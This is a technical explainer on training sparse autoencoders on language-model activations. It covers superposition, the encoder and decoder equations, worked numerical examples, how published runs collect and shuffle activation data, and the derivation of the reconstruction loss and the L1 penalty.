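# Training sparse autoencoders on language-model activations: the dataset, the reconstruction loss and the sparsity penalty

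## What activations are and what a sparse autoencoder does with them

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger network, usually a language model. It encodes one list of those numbers using a few active units from a much larger set, then rebuilds the list from those units alone. Researchers hope that each unit stands for one recognisable concept, such as Arabic script or legal terms, so that a person can see which concepts the language model represents at a given word. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research in which people try to explain a trained network's behaviour from its inner workings.

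### From text to activation vectors

A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The text it processes at once is its context, and most models predict the next token at every position in the context. Almost all language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position on its own.

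The residual stream connects the layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. Each token has a vector in the stream, which starts as a fixed list of numbers for that token. Each attention block and each MLP reads this vector and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the starting list and all the outputs added so far. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

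An activation vector is a copy of the list of numbers a model computes at one layer, for one token in one context. A 1,000-token context therefore yields 12,000 residual-stream vectors in a 12-layer model. Each vector also depends on the surrounding text, because attention mixes in information from other tokens. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, showed this for the word "left" in BERT, an early 12-layer transformer. They decomposed the model's vectors into learned directions, one of which responds to "left". At the input, that direction responded about equally to every sense of the word. By the fourth layer, it responded much more strongly to the verb, as in leaving a house. Its activation alone then separated the verb from other uses with an F1 score (which combines misses and false alarms) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a copy of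 BERT further trained to tag parts of speech.

Researchers can also copy the vector from inside the MLP. The MLP multiplies the residual-stream vector by a matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, often the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The results are the MLP's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions.

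### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Sparse autoencoders are needed because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each stands for more than one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that becomes active on Korean text, English dialogue, HTTP requests and academic citations. There is even less reason to interpret single entries of the residual stream, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

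The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which assumes that each feature, meaning a concept the language model itself represents, has its own direction in the space of activations. The model can then store more features than it has dimensions by letting these directions overlap a little. The overlap causes interference: when one feature is active, a reading along a neighbouring direction picks up some of it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. It represented more than two, with some interference, when the features were rarely active.

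*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest case, in which two on/off features $f_1$ and $f_2$ are stored in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. $\text{ReLU}(h)$ recovers $f_1$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ recovers $f_2$, except when both features are on, because $h$ is then zero and both look absent. If each feature is on independently with probability $p$, this readout recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which is 75% at $p = 0.2$ and 99% at $p = 0.01$. A purely linear readout recovers only 50%, however rare the features are.

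Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they may seem, because polysemanticity can have other causes. If two features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also lists rotation as a way polysemanticity can arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example where the training objective causes it. A model has one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it responds to two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Whether trained language models hold their features in superposition, in a form that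 a sparse autoencoder can recover, is still disputed.

### The encoder and the decoder

A sparse autoencoder has one hidden layer. In the form that Bricken and colleagues use, the encoder computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

and the decoder computes

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d .$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, with $n$ entries, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is its reconstruction. The vector $\mathbf{f}$ has $m$ entries, one for each hidden unit, or latent. The encoder matrix $W_e$ has $m$ rows, and each row is the pattern that its latent detects. The decoder matrix $W_d$ has $m$ columns of unit length, and each column is the direction that its latent adds to the reconstruction. These columns form the dictionary, and $m$ is its width. The bias $\mathbf{b}_e$ shifts the threshold at which each latent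 switches on. The bias $\mathbf{b}_d$ is a fixed offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ close to $\mathbf{x}$, with an L1 penalty on the summed size of the latent activations.

The hidden layer is normally wider than the input because, under the superposition hypothesis, a layer with $n$ dimensions can hold more than $n$ features. A method that returns at most $n$ directions, such as principal component analysis, cannot then give each feature its own direction. Nobody knows the right width in advance. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the activations of 512 neurons, which is 1 to 256 times the input width.

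Widening the layer allows many different combinations of latents to reconstruct the same activations. With 512 neurons and 4,096 latents, the reconstruction gives 512 equations in 4,096 unknowns, which generally have infinitely many solutions. For example, in two dimensions with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the vector (1.2, 1.6) can be written as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, or as 2 times the third. A preference for few active latents favors the description that uses only the third direction. If the model built the vector from a few features, the description with fewer latents may be the correct one.

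Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, makes this more precise. If at most $k$ of $d$ features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(d/k)$ can be enough to recover them, given suitable directions and a solver that searches for sparse solutions. For 10 active features out of 100,000, $k \log(d/k)$ is about 92, before the constant factor. The encoder above is much cruder than such a solver because it makes a single pass with no search. Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because it scales to billions of vectors. They also worried that a stronger solver might find features that the language model cannot itself access, whereas a linear map followed by a ReLU is close to what the model's own MLP layers compute.

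### A worked example

Let $\mathbf{x} = (2,\ 0.6,\ 1)$ be a 3-dimensional activation vector, and let the autoencoder have five latents. Let the offset $\mathbf{b}_d$ be (0, 0.5, 0) and every entry of $\mathbf{b}_e$ be −0.2. For simplicity, let each latent's encoder row equal its decoder direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) ties the encoder and decoder matrices in this way.

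Subtracting the offset gives (2, 0.1, 1). The encoder multiplies this vector by each row, entry by entry, sums the products, adds −0.2 and applies the ReLU:

| Latent | Direction | Before the ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −1.48 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | −1.06 | 0 |

Two latents are active. The decoder adds the offset, 1.8 times direction 1 and 0.8 times direction 3, which gives $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = (1.8,\ 0.5,\ 0.8)$. The differences from the original are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, so the squared error is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.09.

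Suppose now that $\mathbf{x} = (-1.2,\ -1.1,\ 0)$, which is the offset plus exactly 2 of direction 4. Latent 4 correctly comes on, at 1.8. But directions 4 and 5 overlap, so latent 5 also comes on, at 0.76. This interference inside the autoencoder brings the squared error to 0.47. Changing latent 5's encoder row to (0, 0, −1.25), while keeping its decoder direction the same, removes the interference because the new row gives 0 on direction 4 and still gives 1 on direction 5. The error drops to 0.04, and the result for the earlier vector does not change. Bricken and colleagues observed the same kind of adjustment in trained autoencoders, where latents with similar decoder directions had encoder rows that pointed further apart. They keep the encoder and decoder matrices separate for that reason.

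### The basic measurements

L0 is the average number of active latents per token. In the example, with the corrected encoder row, two latents are active on one vector and one latent is active on the other, so L0 is 1.5. Reconstruction error is the squared distance between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, which averages 0.065 here.

An error of 0.065 means little until one knows how much the vectors vary, and the size of activation vectors differs between models and between layers. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) corrects for this:

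$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\text{average of } \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\text{variance of } \mathbf{x}}$$

The variance is the average squared distance of the vectors from their mean, which is also the error of an autoencoder that always outputs the mean. For the two example vectors it is 3.53, so the FVU is about 0.018, where 0 would be a perfect reconstruction.

A good reconstruction in this sense can still damage the language model, because squared error weights a direction by how much it varies and not by how much it affects the predictions. Researchers therefore also run the model with $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ in place of $\mathbf{x}$ and measure its prediction loss. Loss recovered places the result on a scale:

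$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{replaced}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

$L_{\text{original}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $L_{\text{replaced}}$ is the loss when reconstructions replace the activations, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when the activations are set to zero. The main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, with 4,096 latents, recovered 79%, and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. These percentages probably overstate the autoencoder's quality, because zeroing a whole MLP layer is an unusually bad baseline. The same team found that a transformer with only a small MLP, trained from scratch, reaches similar percentages.

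Some papers report the rise in loss directly. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained one autoencoder per language model on the vectors from all of its layers, with 32 active latents. The FVU was lower for Google's Gemma 2 2B (0.210) than for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B (0.299). But the loss rose by 1.483 for Gemma and only 0.347 for Llama, so FVU is a poor guide to the rise in loss when comparing different models.

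A dead latent is one that no longer activates on any input. In practice, whether a latent counts as dead depends on how long it must go without activating. Lawson and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without an activation, while Bricken and colleagues check for 12,500 training steps without one, which is about 102 million vectors at 8,192 per step. Counts of dead latents from different papers are so not directly comparable.

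A latent is part of the autoencoder, while a feature is something the language model is supposed to represent. Many papers, including both of the 2023 papers above, call latents "features", which obscures the question of whether the two match. They need not match one to one. When Bricken and colleagues widened their dictionary from 512 to 4,096 latents, the number devoted to base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) went from one to three. The person training the autoencoder chooses the dictionary's width, so the number of latents is not a count of the model's features.

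### Where the method came from

Sparse coding is older than language models. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field described small patches of nature photographs as sums of a few basic patterns. They minimised the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty for spreading activity over many patterns. One of the three penalties they tried was the sum of absolute values, now called the L1 penalty. The 192 patterns they learned were short, oriented edges, much like those that cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to. A follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), focused on codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions. Other researchers later applied sparse coding to word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word, and split "apple" into parts such as fruit, dessert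 and mobile technology. Yun and colleagues then applied it to a transformer, learning a single dictionary for all of BERT's layers, but they still needed an iterative solver to find the coefficients for each vector. In 2022 *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture, replaced the solver with a one-layer autoencoder and recovered the known directions used to generate synthetic data.

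Two papers in 2023 then established the method on language models. Cunningham and colleagues trained autoencoders mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models with 512 and 1,024 dimensions. They tested the latents with automated interpretability, which measures how well a language model's written description of a latent predicts where it activates. The latents scored higher than single dimensions or principal components, but the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion MLP vectors from a one-layer transformer. Arabic script made up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one of their latents was active. The neuron that tracked this latent most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part.

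## How published training runs collect activations

To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers first choose a corpus of ordinary text, a layer of a language model and a site, which is the exact place within the layer where they copy activations. They cut the text into contexts, run the model on each one with its weights frozen, and copy out an activation vector for each token. They then discard some of the vectors, rescale the rest, shuffle them and feed them to the autoencoder in batches, updating the autoencoder's weights once per batch.

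### Six documented runs

Bricken and colleagues describe the dataset for their one-layer transformer in an appendix. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger run at OpenAI, which produced an autoencoder with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. The other four runs produced publicly downloadable suites of autoencoders that cover many layers of a model. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers Google's Gemma 2 models, and *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) covers Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers Gemma 3, and *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families.

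| Run | Language model | Corpus | Tokens | Context length | Batch size | Vectors left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | The Pile (open) | 8 billion | – | 8,192 | All but 250 per context |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | Proprietary | 40 billion | 64 | 131,072 | None stated |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 | Gemma 1 pretraining text | 4 to 16 billion | – | 4,096 | Start, end and padding tokens |
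| He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | SlimPajama (open) | – | Up to 1,024 | – | Start and end tokens |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 | Gemma 3 pretraining text, plus chats | – | – | 4,096 | Start, end and padding tokens |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Qwen pretraining text | – | – | – | Vectors with very large norms |

A dash marks a figure missing from the published account of the training. The newest suites have the most dashes, so their activation data would be hard to reproduce even with the same text.

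The table lists settings that worked well enough to be published. You can't tell from it which settings mattered, because the runs also differ in language model, dictionary width and training loss, and failed runs are mostly missing. Agreement between rows is weaker evidence than it would be if teams chose their settings independently, since they copy each other. For example, McDougall and colleagues kept the shuffling method of the first Gemma suite, and *Qwen-Scope* follows an earlier paper in removing large vectors. Testing whether a step matters requires changing that step alone and training again.

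### Corpus, layer and site

Most teams use text similar to the language model's own training data. Bricken et al. trained both the transformer and the autoencoder on the Pile, an open text collection, which they chose over Anthropic's internal data to make the work easier to reproduce. The Gemma and Qwen suites use private pretraining text, so outsiders can download the autoencoders but can't repeat the training. He et al. sampled from SlimPajama, another open collection, and kept its proportions of web pages, code, books and other sources.

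There is less agreement about models tuned for chat. McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public datasets and generated replies with the corresponding Gemma model. They used the resulting conversations to fine-tune autoencoders they had already trained on the base model. *Qwen-Scope* used pretraining text even for the one instruction-tuned model in its suite. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used FineWeb-Edu, an open corpus, for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. Only training experiments that vary the text can show which choice is best.

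Slightly more evidence supports the choice of layer. Gao and colleagues wanted a layer near the end of the network, where the vectors should contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. They collected activations from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 small, an older open model. Early results on the last layer of GPT-2 small looked worse. But no layer was best on every measure. Latents from earlier layers were easier to explain as simple patterns of tokens, while latents from later layers matched labelled concepts better. Training on earlier layers also took noticeably more tokens to converge.

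The open suites mostly avoid this choice by covering every layer. The two Gemma suites collect activations from three sites in each layer: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP. *Llama Scope* also covers attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, and it adds transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. *Qwen-Scope* covers only the residual stream.

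Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing residual-stream vectors with their reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss more than replacing attention or MLP outputs did, although the FVU was about the same. They suggest this is because later layers receive everything through the residual stream, while a single attention or MLP block adds only a small part of it. A smaller rise in loss at an MLP therefore does not show that the autoencoder there is better.

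### Cutting the text and choosing which vectors to keep

The contexts are usually far shorter than the models' maximum context length. He et al. truncated each document to 1,024 tokens, so the autoencoder was not trained on the rest of longer documents. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), which includes a small training run on Qwen3 models, splits its text into fixed-length chunks instead.

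Gao and colleagues used 64-token contexts in all their experiments, so each token has at most 63 tokens before it, and 31.5 on average. A feature that depends on a longer passage can't appear in the data. They found that vectors at later positions are harder to reconstruct, and suggested that those vectors contain more features. If so, an autoencoder will have a lower error when tested on short contexts than on long documents.

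Researchers can keep all of the vectors a model produces from each context or only a sample. Bricken and colleagues ran 40 million contexts through their transformer and kept 250 vectors from each, which gave 10 billion. Training took 1 million batches and used no vector twice. Sampling gives more variety per stored vector, but it wastes the computation used to produce the discarded vectors, and a large model wastes far more this way than a one-layer transformer. Lieberum and colleagues kept the vector for every ordinary token.

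Bricken and colleagues found that not repeating data was important for the best results, and they list too many tokens per context and repeated passes over the data among the causes of dead latents. They give no figures for either effect. Gao and colleagues' comparison runs on GPT-2 small made six to eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens and still ended with few dead latents, but the runs also reset their dead latents four times during training, which may have hidden any harm from the repetition.

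Most of the suites also exclude special tokens from the autoencoder's data, though the language model still reads them. These tokens mark the start and end of a text or pad short contexts. For instance, He and colleagues put a start marker in front of every document and then exclude its vector.

The first vector in a context is often much longer than the rest, which is one reason to exclude the start of each context. In most layers of GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues measured first-position vectors more than ten times as long as the others. Because the loss uses squared distance, a vector ten times as long can contribute up to 100 times the error, and a few such vectors can dominate training. First positions make up 1.6% of the vectors in 64-token contexts and 0.1% in 1,024-token contexts.

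Removing special tokens doesn't always solve this, since an ordinary word in first position can also have a huge vector. *Qwen-Scope* therefore removes vectors with extremely large norms (lengths). Most of these came from the first token of a sequence, especially in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tests many of the released autoencoders, points out that the Qwen team does not specify the threshold. Anyone who evaluates the suite has to guess which vectors it was trained on.

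### Rescaling the vectors

Activation vectors at some layers and sites are several orders of magnitude longer than at others, which changes the balance between reconstruction error and sparsity. If the vectors at one layer are 100 times as long as at another, the squared error is 10,000 times larger, while a penalty on the number of active latents stays the same. With the same penalty weight λ, the error would dominate the loss at the layer with the longer vectors, and training would leave far more latents active there.

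Most teams deal with this by multiplying all the vectors from a given layer and site by one constant. In the two Gemma suites, the constant makes the average squared norm equal to 1. In work by He and colleagues and in a recipe on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, it makes the average norm equal to $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. The recipe's stated goal is for a given sparsity setting to mean the same thing for transformers of different sizes.

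These two conventions require very different values of λ, so a value copied from a paper is of little use without the paper's normalisation. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so $\sqrt{n}$ is 64 and the squared error is about 4,096 times larger under the second convention. To keep the same balance between reconstruction and sparsity, λ must be about 4,096 times larger for a penalty on the number of active latents, but only about 64 times larger for an L1 penalty, because the latent activations also grow 64-fold.

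Gao and colleagues rescale each vector separately by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing the result by its length. For example, the vector (2, 0.6, 1) has a mean entry of 1.2, so subtracting the mean gives (0.8, −0.6, −0.2), and dividing by the length gives about (0.78, −0.59, −0.20), which has norm 1. This keeps the very long first-position vectors in the dataset but removes their extra weight. Multiplying all vectors by one constant leaves that extra weight in place, which may be why teams that do so also tend to filter vectors out.

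The normalisation method also affects later users. Lieberum and colleagues fold their scaling constant into the autoencoder's weights after training, so users can feed it raw vectors. Dividing each vector by its own length can't be folded into the weights because the divisor changes from vector to vector, so users of OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders have to repeat the normalisation themselves.

### Why vectors from one context need mixing

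Vectors from the same context resemble each other. The tokens of a French court ruling, for example, share a language, a subject and a style, and attention copies information about all three between positions. If researchers feed in vectors from 1,024-token contexts in reading order, a batch of 4,096 covers only four contexts. The update fits the autoencoder to those four texts, and latents for anything else get no useful signal.

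A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the cost. Each update follows an average over the batch, and averages of correlated quantities are noisier. If a batch of $N$ vectors contains $n$ from each context, and their contributions to the update have correlation $\rho$ within a context, the average is as noisy as one over

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent vectors. Take $N = 4{,}096$, $n = 128$ and, purely for illustration, $\rho = 0.1$. Then $N_{\text{eff}}$ is about 300. With one vector from each context it would be the full 4,096.

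The thorough solution is to shuffle the whole dataset, which requires storing it. Bricken and colleagues shuffled together the vectors from their 40 million contexts. If the shuffle was complete, a batch of 8,192 vectors contained on average fewer than one pair from the same context.

A shuffle buffer, a block of memory that holds vectors from many contexts at once, requires fewer resources. In the version that He and colleagues use, the language model fills the buffer, and the autoencoder draws vectors from it in random order. Once the autoencoder has drawn half of them, the language model refills the empty half with vectors from new text, and the program shuffles the whole buffer again.

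If the buffer holds 524,288 vectors from 128-token contexts, it covers 4,096 contexts, and a batch of 4,096 vectors has about one from each. The autoencoder uses up half the buffer in 64 batches, so a new context contributes about 64 of its 128 vectors in the first 64 batches, 32 in the next 64, 16 in the next 64, and so on. The buffer mixes only nearby text, but this is enough to spread each document's vectors across many batches.

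Lieberum and colleagues stored their activation vectors on disk but shuffled them only within buckets of about a million. If their training contexts had 1,024 tokens, as their test sequences did, a batch would contain about four vectors from each context in the bucket. They guess that a perfect shuffle would not help much, but say they did not check this systematically.

### The evidence on shuffling

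One small experiment suggests even this much mixing may be unnecessary. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, an informal post, reports on autoencoders for a one-layer transformer with 128-token contexts and batches of 4,096. The author normally used a shuffled buffer of 524,288 tokens and expected training to get much worse without it, but all three unshuffled runs reached the best trade-off between L0 and loss recovered, slightly ahead of comparable shuffled runs.

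This is weak evidence for skipping shuffling. The order of the documents was still random, so only the vectors within each document stayed together. Most runs in the post trained on only about 245 million tokens, and some of the runs behind the shuffling result were even shorter. The author thinks the shorter training makes the result stronger, since the unshuffled runs did well with less data. An early test on another model was ambiguous, and the author doesn't recommend giving up shuffling. The measures also don't show whether the latents are interpretable.

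Leo Gao, the first author of the OpenAI paper, took a different view in the comments on *A list of 45 mech interp project ideas from Apollo Research*. He was confident that training without shuffling eventually reaches the same result if the learning rate and batch size are well tuned. He said it is less efficient, though, and guessed from preliminary experiments and intuition that the difference is substantial.

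Another commenter doubted this for batches as large as Gao's. Even without shuffling, a batch of 131,072 vectors from 64-token contexts covers 2,048 contexts. Gao gave an 80% probability that such a batch would be substantially less efficient than 131,072 independent vectors, once both were well tuned. He argued that a correlated batch acts like a smaller independent one, but the autoencoder still has to process every vector in it. In the extreme case, where all 64 vectors from a context are identical, 63 out of every 64 computations are wasted. This corresponds to $\rho = 1$ in the formula above, which gives an $N_{\text{eff}}$ of 2,048. With $\rho = 0.1$, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is about 18,000.

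The commenter partly agreed, reasoning that larger models probably share more information across a context, so skipping the shuffle would do more harm. That could also reconcile Gao's view with the small experiment, because a one-layer transformer can move information between positions only once. But the exchange includes no measured comparison on a large model. Shuffling takes few resources compared with running the language model, so teams can reasonably keep doing it without knowing how much it helps.

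Gao and colleagues chose a batch size of 131,072 mainly to spread the work over many processors. On GPT-2 small, they found that different batch sizes converged to about the same loss if they tuned the other settings. The 32-fold difference between their batch size and that of the Gemma suites therefore probably affects training speed more than the final autoencoder.

Reported batch sizes may be in different units, so they aren't always directly comparable. SAELens, a widely used training library, measures batches in tokens, according to Decode Research's *Training SAEs*. The small Qwen3 run in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* has a batch size of 16, which presumably means 16 chunks of text.

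### Storing vectors or generating them during training

Activation vectors take up far more space than the text they come from. Consider 500 million tokens and the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. At 2 bytes per number, one layer comes to

$$500{,}000{,}000 \times 2{,}304 \times 2 \approx 2.3 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes},$$

or about 2.3 terabytes. The tokens themselves would fit in 2 gigabytes. All 26 layers would need about 60 terabytes, and published runs often use more tokens and more bytes per number.

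Lieberum and colleagues stored all their activations. They used 4 bytes per number, so 8 billion vectors from a single site and layer of Gemma 2 9B took about 100 tebibytes (about 110 terabytes). The whole project saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 petabytes). The second suite took about 110 petabytes, according to its release announcement, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

Teams store the vectors because running the language model again would cost even more. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter, Gemma 2 9B needs about 18 billion operations per token. Training an autoencoder with 131,072 latents on one of its residual-stream vectors needs about 6 billion. A team that trains several autoencoders on the same site, with different widths and sparsity settings, would repeat the larger computation each time it regenerated the vectors. Lieberum and colleagues calculate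 that storing vectors for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They add that generating vectors during training makes more sense if disk space is limited, the disks are slow, or the team already knows exactly which settings it wants.

He and colleagues generated their vectors during training, using the half-emptied buffer described above, which let them train an autoencoder for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single A100 graphics processor. They estimate that storing the vectors would have required about 2 terabytes of disk space and a read speed of at least 500 megabytes per second. At 8 kilobytes per vector, 2 terabytes holds only about 250 million vectors, so their estimate is for a much smaller dataset than the Gemma suites used. However, their language model must recompute the same vectors for each new dictionary width at a site.

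Disk speed can limit training as much as disk space, because an autoencoder is so shallow that it processes its data quickly. To keep one autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B busy, Lieberum and colleagues needed to read more than a gibibyte per second. They had several training jobs share the same servers. Each server holds a buffer of batches and keeps replacing the oldest with new ones, so jobs that run at different speeds get different data, or the same data in a different order. The team considered the gain in efficiency well worth this inconsistency, but two autoencoders in the suite that are supposed to differ only in sparsity may also differ slightly in their training data.

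## The reconstruction loss and the L1 penalty, derived

For one activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, the standard training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i .$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the other is the L1 penalty, a coefficient λ times the sum of the latent activations. The sum needs no absolute values because the ReLU keeps the activations at zero or above. Training averages the loss over a batch and adjusts the weights to lower it. If λ is zero, the loss does not penalize using thousands of latents per token. If λ is very large, the loss is lowest when every latent is off and the output is the same offset for every input.

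### One gradient step

Let $\mathbf{d}_i$ be the decoder direction of latent $i$, and let $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ be the part of the vector that the reconstruction misses. For an active latent,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i} = \lambda - 2\,\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i .$$

In the gradient of the loss with respect to a latent's activation, the L1 penalty contributes λ regardless of the activation's size. The reconstruction error contributes more when the latent's direction aligns with the part of the input missing from the reconstruction. A gradient step raises the activation if the sum of the two terms is negative and lowers it if the sum is positive.

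In the worked example from the background, the vector (2, 0.6, 1) had the reconstruction (1.8, 0.5, 0.8), so $\mathbf{r}$ = (0.2, 0.1, 0.2). Latent 1 has the direction (1, 0, 0) and an activation of 1.8. With λ = 0.1, the derivative of the loss with respect to this activation is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. If the encoder and decoder are separate matrices and the learning rate is 0.05, the gradient step adds 0.015 to the latent's encoder bias and 0.015 times the centred input (2, 0.1, 1) to its encoder row. The activation on the same vector then rises to about 1.89. With λ = 1, the derivative would be +0.6 and the activation would fall to about 1.62.

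The decoder direction also moves by an amount proportional to $f_i\mathbf{r}$. Here the step adds (0.036, 0.018, 0.036) to it. λ does not appear in this update, so the penalty affects the dictionary only through the activations.

Inactive latents get no update, because the ReLU is flat below zero. In the example, latent 2 was off because its value before the ReLU was −0.1. Switching it on slightly would lower the loss at λ = 0.1, since its direction is also missing from the reconstruction, but no gradient reaches its weights. A latent that is off for every vector therefore tends to stay dead. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) call this feature starvation in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*.

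### Why the penalty measures size and not number

Researchers judge sparsity by L0, the number of active latents, but gradient descent cannot minimize L0 directly. The count jumps when a latent crosses zero, but lowering an activation from 0.8 to 0.7 does not change it. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, so it does not indicate which latents to turn down. The L1 penalty pushes every active latent towards zero with the same force, and the latents that contribute least to the reconstruction reach zero.

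The sum of the activations is often a good guide to the number of active latents. The vector (1.2, 1.6) from the background could be represented by two latents with activations 1.2 and 1.6, or by a single latent with activation 2. The sums are 2.8 and 2, so the L1 penalty is lower for the sparser representation.

The L1 penalty does not always favor the description with the fewest active latents. Suppose the vector is (0, 0, 1.2). Two latents with directions (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0, 0.6), each with activation 1, rebuild it exactly, and their activations sum to 2. Three latents with directions (0.6, 0, 0.8), (−0.3, 0.52, 0.8) and (−0.3, −0.52, 0.8), each with activation 0.5, also rebuild it, up to rounding, but their activations sum to only 1.5, so the L1 penalty is lower with three latents than with two.

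### The rescaling loophole

The loss as written can be reduced without changing the reconstruction or making the activations sparser. Suppose a latent has an activation of 2. Doubling its decoder direction and halving its encoder row and bias changes the activation to 1. The output is identical and the same latents are active, but this latent's penalty has halved. Repeating this rescaling brings the penalty as close to zero as one likes.

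The 2023 papers close the loophole by fixing the length of every decoder direction at 1. Bricken and colleagues at first reset the lengths after each gradient step. This interfered with the Adam optimiser, whose running averages of past gradients included changes in length that the reset then undid. Removing the part of the gradient parallel to each direction before the step gave them a small but real reduction in loss. For latent 1 above, that would leave (0, 0.018, 0.036) of the decoder update. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses both the unit length and the gradient correction.

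The alternative is to let the lengths vary and include them in the penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\| .$$

Halving $f_i$ and doubling $\mathbf{d}_i$ now leaves the penalty unchanged. The April 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* introduced this form, and the team believed it was the most important change to their training since 2023. After training, they multiply each latent's encoder row and bias by the length of its decoder direction, then divide the direction by that length. This gives an equivalent autoencoder with unit-length decoder directions.

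That conversion also shows that the two repairs allow the same solutions at the same loss, so any advantage of the newer form must come from how it changes training. The evidence for an advantage is indirect, because the team changed several things at once and did not test every change separately. With all the changes together, fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. But when Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used the same loss on Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, about 2% of latents were dead in a dictionary of 1 million and 65% in one of 34 million.

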